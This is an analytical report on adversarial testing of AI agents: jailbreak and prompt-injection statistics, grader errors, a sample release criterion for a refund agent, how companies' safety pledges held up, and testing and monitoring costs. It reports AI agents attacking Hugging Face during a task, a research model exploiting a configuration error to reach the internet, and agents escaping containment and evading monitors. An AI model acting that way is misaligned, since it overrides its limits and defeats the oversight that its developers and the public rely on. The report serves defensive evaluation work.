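Pass criteria also need a limit on retests. An earlier version of the shop's rule restarted the count after every failure. Under that version, an agent with a true failure rate of 1 percent would reach the required 299 clean emails in a row after about 1,900 emails on average, even if nobody fixed anything. The rule works only if the developers must change the agent after each failure and the shop limits the number of retests.

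The 95 percent figure is only a convention, and Kaur shows how to replace it with the owners' estimate of the stakes. Suppose that releasing an unsafe system would do a hundred times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, and that the owners initially think the attack success rate is equally likely to be 1 percent, which is unsafe, or 0.5 percent, which is acceptable. They would then need 915 attack attempts without a success before release made sense. If the two rates were 0.1 and 0.05 percent, they would need 9,204.

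### Attackers who try again

A thief with *k* independent tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The table compares what this means for the shop with the number of clean emails it would need:

| True rate per email | Thief succeeds within 10 tries | Within 100 tries | Within 1,000 tries | Clean emails needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% | 299 |
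| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 29,956 |

The owners should therefore start from the number of tries they expect a thief to get and work backwards. If they want a thief with 100 tries to have less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding, the success rate per email must be below about 0.05 percent. Showing that takes about 5,800 clean emails, or 58 for every try the thief gets. Limiting how many emails one person may send would reduce both the risk and the testing needed.

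Success rates that look low can still be too high for this purpose. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5 percent for the most resistant model to 8.5 percent for the least. At a rate of 0.5 percent, the formula gives a thief with 100 tries a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

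Repeating a forbidden request can be enough to get a harmful answer. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 forbidden requests to Llama 2-7B, a small, old model, without an attack. A grader following a written rubric judged none of the answers harmful when the model answered each request once, but judged at least one answer harmful for half of the requests when the model answered each 100 times.

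Some AI developers publish separate results for different numbers of attack attempts. VentureBeat compared safety documents and reported that Anthropic did this for Opus 4.8, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 and Google published no prompt-injection test for its Gemini 3 models. A buyer can't tell from a single score how a model would hold up against an attacker who keeps trying.

The attack success rate also depends on where the attack takes place. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts against Anthropic's Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. A criterion therefore has to specify the setting and which safeguards are on.

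### Why real attempts don't follow the formula

In tests by the security firm Gray Swan, strong prompt injections against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on a single attempt, 33.6 percent within ten attempts and 63 percent within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula would have predicted about 38 percent for ten attempts and 99 percent for 100.

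This is probably because some targets are much easier than others. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding in ten of 100 scenarios and no chance in the other 90, the average success rate is 1 percent. The formula then predicts that 63 scenarios will fall within 100 tries, but no more than ten ever will. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the chance of every attempt failing shrinks exponentially for any single problem, but the average over many problems can improve much more slowly because the hard ones remain. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the differences between requests with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities. Under this model, when the number of attempts *N* is large, the share of requests still unbroken falls in proportion to *N* raised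 to a negative power.

NIST recommends looking at the results for individual tasks as well as the total, and testing over multiple attempts. The shop should count refunds and leaked records separately, since an agent that almost never pays a thief but often reveals addresses could still have a low combined rate of successful attacks.

Adaptive attackers violate the independence assumption in a more dangerous way. A thief who learns from the agent's first refusal has a better chance with the second email, and once he finds a wording that works, his next attempt is close to certain to succeed. The formula, applied to the rate from the stored emails, may therefore greatly understate his chance of success. Consistent with this, many published defences resisted fixed attacks and then failed against adaptive ones.

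An adaptive tester's whole campaign also counts as one trial, however many emails she sends. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, gives each such trial a fixed budget.

That makes statistical confidence expensive. If five skilled testers each run a separate campaign and all fail, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate of similar testers is 45 percent. To bring the bound below 10 percent, the shop would need 29 campaigns with no successes, and few shops could afford that.

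Fixed tests have a milder version of this problem when many emails come from the same template. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of emails per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. If the shop wrote its 300 emails from 12 templates, with 25 emails each and a correlation of 0.1, they would count as only about 88 independent emails. After a run with no failures, the upper bound would be roughly 3.4 percent instead of 1 percent. The correction is approximate, and the shop can't estimate the correlation from such a run, so it would have to assume a cautious value.

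Counting also goes wrong when a report mixes units. Kaur cites the document Anthropic published with the Claude 2 model, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't say how many were harmful. Readers could estimate the share of prompts that ever produced a harmful response, but not the chance that the next response a user received would be harmful.

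### Turning effort into risk

An effort-based threshold suits adaptive attackers better because it counts effort across the whole campaign, but the owner still needs a reason to choose 40 hours over 400. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that developers can make transparent release decisions if they set thresholds on measured safeguard effectiveness. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which the institute worked on with outside researchers, gives a detailed proposal for doing so.

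The hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer wants to show that the assistant with safeguards doesn't increase expected harm by more than a threshold, *T*. This threshold could be a number of deaths or a sum of money per year.

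Experts first write a representative set of requests that such a person would make at each stage. They keep the set from the people building the safeguards, who might otherwise tune the system to it. Red-teamers then try to get the requests fulfilled, in any order and with any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as one from the same assistant without safeguards.

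This produces a curve for each red-teamer, relating the hours spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled. When a red-teamer would have been banned, the developer tells them and adds to their recorded hours the time a separate team needed to get around a ban. The developer doesn't enforce the bans during the test because that would leave red-teamers less time to look for weaknesses. The developer then combines the curves and extrapolates from them.

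The next step is what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. Expected annual harm is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from each success, *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers persist, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds. The red team's results affect only *p*(*t*). If someone needs six weeks to do a certain amount of work with an unguarded assistant, and another 18 weeks to evade the safeguards along the way, then after 24 weeks he has the chance of success he would otherwise have had after six.

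As an invented example, suppose attackers make 20 attempts a year and each success causes $100 million in damage. Half of the attackers give up after eight weeks and the other half after 24 weeks. They spend three hours evading the safeguards for every hour of useful work.

| | Chance of success after 8 weeks | After 24 weeks | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.4% | 1.5% | $19 million |
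| Assistant without safeguards | 3% | 10% | $130 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.5% | 2% | $25 million |

The guarded assistant adds 6 million dollars of expected damage per year, so the developer can release it if *T* is 10 million dollars. The unguarded assistant would add 111 million dollars per year and fail at that threshold.

Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep working after release, searching public and criminal sources for new methods as real attackers would, while the developer updates the risk estimate. The developer must improve the safeguards or restrict access before the estimate exceeds *T*. In one simulation, the risk took three months to exceed *T* after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a one-month deadline for responding, which they call an arbitrary choice, was short enough.

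### Which assumptions are hardest to support

The uplift model has six stated assumptions:

- Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks.
- A fixed number of attempts occurs each year, spread evenly.
- The attempts are independent.
- The assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.
- Attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards.
- Attackers make a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from more.

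Clymer and colleagues say that some of these are false, but that a developer can make them all conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. They also warn that overly cautious evaluations would "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

The assumptions about the red team are among the easier to support. A developer can hire people with a record of defeating safeguards, pay them bonuses for success and exclude anyone who owns shares in the company. It is harder to show that the requests are representative when there are many routes to harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing harms that are especially easy to get help with.

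The numbers about attackers have the weakest support. Experts have to estimate how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much damage a success would cause, and the red team can't check any of these estimates. In the example, if there are 40 attempts a year instead of 20, the added damage is 12 million dollars and the assistant fails, even though the red team's results are the same. The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change how often people try. That seems doubtful to me, since news of an easy method could attract people who wouldn't otherwise try.

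The method also depends on harm taking a long time. Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving threats as an open problem, and the refund agent faces one. A thief who finds an email that works can reuse it within minutes, so the shop needs automatic payment limits and a same-day response. But the shop can estimate a thief's earnings from its own refund cap, which is far easier than estimating the damage from a rare catastrophe.

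### Who decides whether an attack worked

All of these figures depend on a grader. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models with three graders. The first grader counted any answer without a familiar refusal phrase as a success, and it found that one attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases. Another grader, which used the written rubric, found four successes in the same 150. When the researchers checked 50 of the answers to this attack, 31 had only restated the request. For a different attack, the third grader found no successes where the rubric grader found 56, so the shop can't solve the problem by choosing the grader that reports the fewest successes.

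A poor grader can produce mostly false alarms when real successes are rare. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-team tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, but most were refusals that quoted the forbidden phrase. It estimates that common pattern-matching graders catch about 90 percent of real successes but also flag about 30 percent of harmless answers. If 10 of 1,000 attempts really succeed, such a grader reports about 306 successes, nine of them real.

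When the grader misses a successful attack, the result looks better than it should, and nobody is prompted to check it as they would be after a false alarm. If the grader catches only 90 percent of successful attacks, the shop needs about 332 attempts with no recorded success, instead of 299, to show a rate below 1 percent, even if the grader never raises a false alarm. People outside the product team should therefore check some of the answers that the grader passed as well as those it flagged.

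*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale, an AI company that sells red-teaming, grades conversations. The team agrees on what counts as a violation before testing. Graders then score the user's request before reading the response, because a request looks more malicious when the response is dangerous than when it is harmless. They separately score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, and they consider the whole conversation so that an attacker can't escape notice by asking for a tool in pieces. The two scores determine the severity. For example, if the model supplies a working scanner for security flaws, the finding is medium when the user wanted to check his own code and critical when he named a target.

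The shop can follow the same order by labelling every test email "owed" or "not owed" before the agent sees it. The shop can then decide most cases by checking the payment log, without relying on anyone's opinion.

### Honest customers

A refund agent that refuses everyone passes every attack test. The criterion therefore also needs a limit on how often the agent refuses legitimate requests, and the same version of the agent must meet both limits.

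Refusing malicious requests and answering legitimate ones can conflict. Anthropic reports that in cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. A developer can sometimes do well on both, since Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and some of the lowest rates of wrongful refusal among recent models. Oathout and colleagues also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. They test for it by phrasing one topic in four ways and checking whether the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

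The shop could choose its limit by counting how many customers would be wrongly refused. If it receives 950 honest refund requests a month, a wrongful refusal rate of 2 percent means that 19 people have to ask an employee for help, which a small shop can probably manage. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 2 percent, it can send 500 honest test requests and allow at most four wrongful refusals. Some of the test requests should be angry, badly spelled or confused, since filters that block attackers may also block customers who write this way.

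### The refund agent's criterion

The shop can now write its criterion on one page. The automated test uses 8,400 hostile emails, with no more than five from any template. If the correlation within each template is 0.1, they give as much information as about 6,000 independent emails, which is enough for the limit based on 100 tries. Five adaptive testers can't give similar statistical confidence, so the 40-hour limit rests partly on a judgement about what theft would earn. The criterion also settles the dispute over lying customers by making the carrier's record decisive.

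| Part | What the shop writes on day one |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To make theft by email unprofitable and keep customers' records private. |
| Asset | The shop's refund money, and every customer's name, address and purchases. |
| Attacker | Anyone who can send email and open an ordinary customer account, and who knows how the defences work. We assume that he has no employee's password and no access to another customer's account. |
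| Violation | The system pays a refund that the order and carrier records don't support, or shows anyone another customer's data. If the carrier has lost track of a parcel, a false claim about it goes to the fraud team and doesn't count here. |
| Test strength | The complete system, in a test copy of the shop, faces 8,400 new hostile emails. Five outside testers then attack it for 40 hours each, working separately, with a full description of its defences. Each must first have broken an older version with a known hole. |
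| Threshold | No violations in the automated test, and none by any tester within 40 hours. If a tester continues and succeeds later, the developers investigate, but the agent doesn't fail. |
| Honest customers | The same version wrongly refuses no more than four of 500 legitimate requests. |
| Grader | A program compares payments with the orders and searches replies for other customers' data. Someone outside the product team checks everything it flags and 300 replies it doesn't. The security adviser settles disputes. |
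| Decision rule | The agent passes only if it meets every limit. If fewer than five testers qualify, there is no result. After a failure, the developers must change the system and face new emails and new testers. After two failed retests, the owners review the design. |
| After release | The payment program stops automatic refunds at 1,000 dollars a day. Testers try new attacks every month. After any confirmed violation, employees approve all refunds from that day until the agent passes again. |
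| Exception rule | Only the managing director may release the agent after a failure. She signs a statement of the result, the expected loss, her reasons and an expiry date no more than 30 days away. The test report still says "failed". |

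## Whether criteria hold when the release date comes

The shop's owners could cross out any line of their one-page criterion in launch week. Since 2023, the largest AI companies have published similar commitments, and some of these have come under pressure from a deadline, a rival or an alarming test result.

Judging whether a company keeps to its criteria at the deadline requires knowing when it wrote them, as well as what it did. Managers who see a bad result can write a strict rule that afternoon and obey it. That may be sensible, but it doesn't show that they would have kept a rule they wrote a year earlier.

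### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy required stricter safeguards if a model reached a stated level of dangerous ability. If the company couldn't put them in place in time, it would pause development and deployment.

Anthropic wrote this pledge long before it built the models that would be judged against it. It defined the nearer sets of safeguards in detail but deliberately left the later ones largely undefined (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, traces the pledge's exceptions through its versions. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From the second version on, it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous threshold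 without equivalent protection.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. It promises a delay in only two situations, both involving an Anthropic model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own protections match theirs. Many of the stricter safeguards it once promised are now recommendations for the whole industry.

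Anthropic's main reason is that a pause by one developer might make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It concedes that this situation hasn't arisen yet. It also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because stronger models were available by the time it ended. One company may also be unable to build some of the safeguards alone. The research institute RAND describes its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

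Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy rewarded Anthropic for not noticing danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund worry that the public will react less to a report that admits unacceptable risk but justifies a release anyway than to a pause. They still mildly favour the change because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, note that it lowered none of its existing safeguards, and prefer honesty about constraints to a commitment that nobody would follow.

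Openly withdrawing a promise before it has to be kept is better than breaking it in launch week, but it means nobody will find out whether the promise would have held. One part of this promise came close to being tested. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it liked. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one. By then Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it did at least some of the required work anyway. Still, a company that raises a threshold while its models are approaching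 it can't later cite that threshold as proof of restraint.

A revision to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, in November the company paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. The announcement came eleven days after the company's stock market debut, when investors might have preferred a launch.

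Anthropic paused nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause. That is decent evidence that it will make sacrifices, but not that it will keep to a criterion. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, Amodei will extend the delay if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Only Anthropic can tell when it is satisfied. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future models, a measure that is easier to check, at least for someone with access.

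Anthropic also met a goal that it had set early. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic set the goal on 19 February, with a target date of January 2027. The goal was to develop an internal method that found jailbreaks in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for the flaws they report. Anthropic declared success on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties that it ran between April and September, so the goal came before the results it was judged against. But Anthropic graded itself, the test was whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate", and meeting the goal wasn't a condition for releasing any model.

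### OpenAI's halts in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to complete a test task. OpenAI then paused work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement-learning training of the latest models it meant to deploy, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

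In the next halt, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

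OpenAI had written part of this standard in advance, since its Preparedness Framework already required safeguards during the development of Critical models. But the detailed security requirements came later. OpenAI says it held back its larger runs "while we established higher bars" for their training environments. Much of the halted work therefore failed a standard that OpenAI had tightened after the project began. A rule that lets a company raise its standard but not lower it would allow this, and OpenAI accepted significant delays. But the episode can't show that OpenAI would keep to a standard set beforehand.

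On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model. It planned to release Astra soon but limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The restricted Astra might have met the framework's original limit of medium risk after safeguards, but outsiders can't check this against an official score because the 2025 revision removed the medium level. Fortune (2025) reported that the revision's allowance for rivals' releases could extend even to a model with critical risk.

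Later in September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The company had teams of AI agents attack its containment, and they found weaknesses that let them escape. After making repairs and improving its monitoring and shutdown systems, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

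OpenAI reported that the exercise had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This would be a reasonable criterion if OpenAI had defined "trivially" and set the criterion before the exercise. Most of the conditions OpenAI described meeting were tasks (testing the defences, fixing what the agents found, improving the monitoring), and a company can complete all of them and still fail the next test.

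Outside reviewers could check this, but so far their checks have been incomplete. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research said on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

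OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, a model that thezvi's headline called "insufficiently aligned". Somebody evidently applied a standard and stopped the launch because of it, but that doesn't show that anyone had set the standard in advance. OpenAI's published requirement is "stronger evidence" of aligned behaviour, and reviewers can decide how much stronger after they have seen the evidence.

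Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed incidents that the company could hardly overlook. The shop's criterion has to hold for less striking results, such as three successes in forty attempts, which a tired manager can easily explain away.

### What twelve companies have put in writing

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025, since revised) assesses companies' commitments, not their conduct. Researchers at SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0 percent on a criterion it didn't mention and 100 percent for an exemplary commitment. One researcher scored each section, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

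Anthropic scored highest overall with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting commitments that others have already written.

Six of the criteria bear directly on whether a model should go ahead:

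| What the researchers looked for | Highest score |
|---|---|
| A clear process for deciding whether to proceed | 75%, by six companies |
| A firm commitment to halt development if safeguards fall short | 50%, by four companies |
| Proof that protections against theft of the model meet their threshold | 50%, by Amazon |
| Proof that safeguards against misuse meet their threshold | 25%, by six companies |
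| A numerical threshold for safeguards against misuse | 10% |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0% |

Companies have mostly written down who will decide, but they have written much less about which test results should determine the decision. The study gives a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent as an example of the kind of threshold that is missing. Without a number or something equally definite, nobody can prove in advance that the safeguards will be good enough, and it's hard to show afterwards that they weren't.

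The scores have limits. They measure what a company promises, not whether it keeps the promise or whether the promised process is any good. Telling "partially addressed" (25 percent) from "moderately addressed" (50 percent) takes judgement. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers scored Anthropic's policy as it stood in May 2025, when it still included the pause pledge.

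Some commitments changed during the study. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests, and the final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. The sequence looks bad, though xAI could fairly answer that a draft isn't a commitment. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as substantially accelerating AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version kept "substantially accelerating" but dropped the example. The researchers found no clear justification for such changes, and contrast this with Anthropic's long public explanation of version 3.0.

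### How a criterion fails while its name stays the same

A company that wants to ship can keep its criterion as written and still pass by making the test easier or changing what counts as a failure.

The easiest way to get around the criteria is to weaken the red team. Each of the shop's five testers must first have broken an older version of the agent, but if the product team picks a version with an obvious hole, five poor testers will qualify. Somebody outside the project should therefore choose the testers and the old version, and must be able to refuse approval. Even companies with a formal review body don't always give it that power. According to the SaferAI researchers, OpenAI's leaders can decide without the company's Safety Advisory Group, though the board can reverse their decision.

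Tests can also weaken without any plan to cheat. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that it had run some evaluations without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and had finished one round three days after its three-month deadline. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and began tracking the gaps in its methods. It also extended the three-month interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That reason is plausible, and outsiders can weigh it because Anthropic published the lapses and the change.

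Narrowing the scope is harder to notice. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards and, in the same month, amended a footnote to its policy so that the standard still called ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Publication is the natural remedy, and it worked here to the extent that a public change log records the amendment. The shop needn't publish anything, but it could give each tester a dated copy of the day-one page. A tester who later finds the order database out of bounds would then know that someone had changed the test.

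A team can also keep the test and lower the rating of what it finds. Suppose a tester gets the agent to refund a delivered order. According to the shop's page, false claims about lost parcels go to the fraud team, so the product team might try to send the finding there. The carrier's record should settle where it belongs, but only if someone without a stake in the launch checks it. An outside auditor could do this if allowed to question the rating itself. Anthropic's policy provides for a third-party review about once a year, but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that staff had rated every finding without checking whether the ratings were correct.

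Anthropic's outside review goes further and covers the quality of the reasoning in its Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of its models and come out every three to six months. Version 3.0 required this review only when the public report on a highly capable model left out important information. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, can also request a review.

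Repeated renewals can make a temporary exception permanent. The shop's managing director may release a failed agent for 30 days. If she signs the same statement six times, the agent will have run below the standard for half a year, and each signature will have felt like a formality. The shop should keep a dated register showing who approved each exception, why, when it expires and how often she has renewed it. Someone other than her should have to consent to a second renewal. Anthropic's Risk Reports partly serve as such a register, because the company must report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, but the policy sets no expiry date for those departures.

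### What the law can add

All of these devices depend on a company's willingness to keep them, and a law can take away some of that choice. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its framework. The SaferAI researchers point out that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. Investors recently valued Anthropic at about $1.3 trillion, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than a millionth of the company's value. Such a law also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since vague promises are hard to violate.

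The European Union asks more directly for criteria through its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give their frameworks to the AI Office. The code also calls for them to define measurable tiers for the main risks, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, and to justify how they will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. A signatory therefore has to write down part of its standard before a model reaches it. But each signatory chooses its own tiers, and the code bases them mainly on what the model can do rather than on how much attack its safeguards can withstand.

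*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include risk assessment, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in the companies. Amodei wants government agencies or third parties to run mandatory tests. Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that, by Anthropic's own reasoning, if the company can't keep a strict bar because its rivals won't, it should press for a law that holds all of them to one. Such a law would remove the main reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge. Legislators would still have to decide what result counts as a failure, and would face the same temptation to write "acceptable" and put off setting a number.

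## What adversarial testing costs and what it buys

The outside testers in the shop's one-page criterion will need 200 hours in total, and the shop also has to pay people to grade the replies and fix the faults.

### Where the money goes

Testers' fees cover only part of the hours in an outside red-team campaign, because some of the work comes before the first attack. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes how the company's staff prepare: they work out which threats matter most, recruit people with the right knowledge (of natural science, cybersecurity, regional politics or particular languages), decide which models the testers may use, and settle the format of their reports.

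Prizes and bounties pay for success instead of time. More than 500 people attacked AI agents in the competition for 20,000 dollars in prizes, which is less than 40 dollars per participant. That is cheap, but it excludes the cost of the organisers' work and the computing. Organisers also can't make any particular participant try hard.

Automated red-teaming replaces spending on wages with spending on computing power. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, because human teams struggle to keep up with all the ways to attack AI agents. OpenAI trained GPT-Red over many rounds of attacks on other models as they learned to defend themselves, so the company had to pay for training the attacker as well as running it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks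 for one family of models.

Outside testers also take up the developer's time. When the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards in 2025, OpenAI built custom configurations for the testers and sorted through more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some reports led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforces its policies, and others to retrain classifiers, the programs that flag harmful use.

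Delay may be the biggest drawback of adversarial testing, and it is easy to leave out of the budget. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had taken substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not say how much it spent. In November OpenAI said that its safety requirements were slowing the release of models.

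Adversarial testing may also inconvenience customers if the company responds to the findings by blocking more requests. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards against cyberattacks block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones. OpenAI acknowledges that this can get in the way of legitimate users, and lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

### The published figures

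The UK AI Security Institute reports its effort in hours of expert time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the main figures, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) adds a later one. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports OpenAI's campaign against its own research environment in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) gives a dollar price for a search of ordinary software.

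| Date | Work | Stated effort or cost | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2025 | The Institute attacks two leading systems' safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes for one, over 7 hours for the other | A universal jailbreak in both | UK AI Security Institute |
| May 2026 | The Institute attacks the newest ChatGPT model | About 6 hours | The model gives hacking tips | The Star |
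| July 2026 | OpenAI searches GPT-5.6 for universal jailbreaks automatically | Over 700,000 GPU hours | Jailbreaks that OpenAI used to improve its safeguards | OpenAI |
| August 2026 | OpenAI monitors its models' work | About 20% of the inference compute being monitored | Alerts about suspicious activity | OpenAI |
| October 2026 | AI agents attack OpenAI's research environment | Hundreds of billions of tokens | Previously unknown flaws | Diario TI |
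| October 2026 | AI agents look for flaws in the Linux kernel | $1,213,430 | 948 distinct flaws with working exploits | Help Net Security |

Assuming rough prices makes these units easier to compare. OpenAI counts its GPU hours in "A100e", presumably meaning the equivalent of an hour on Nvidia's A100 chip. If an hour costs 1 to 2 dollars, the 700,000-hour search cost between 0.7 and 1.4 million dollars. If a million tokens cost 5 dollars, every hundred billion tokens in the other campaign cost 500,000 dollars. These prices are guesses, and OpenAI presumably pays less for its own computing than it charges customers. By this rough estimate, each of the three automated campaigns used one to a few million dollars' worth of computing.

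These figures don't show what share of a project's budget went to adversarial testing. Without knowing the total computing that went into GPT-5.6, nobody can tell whether the 700,000 GPU hours were a large or a tiny fraction of it. A buyer comparing two developers' efforts would also need to know what each spent on engineers and outside testers.

### The 20 percent for monitoring

Monitoring isn't a test, but it is the only item in the table that OpenAI states as a share. It adds roughly 20% to the compute used for inference, the work a model does to produce output. A job that uses 1,000 GPU hours of inference would need roughly 200 more for monitoring.

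The system's detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power. The investigators examine the model's tool use, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. A job that often triggers the detectors should therefore take more computing power to monitor, which may be one reason OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially.

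A red-team campaign costs the same whether a thousand or a million people later use the system. Monitoring costs grow with use and continue for as long as the system runs, so a company that budgets for monitoring as a one-off pre-launch expense will run short of money for it.

The company has to test the response as well as the detector. When a research model gained limited internet access on 20 September, the monitoring system detected it in under 15 minutes, according to Diario TI. OpenAI had planned for the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later. A rehearsal might have found that fault at little cost.

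### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

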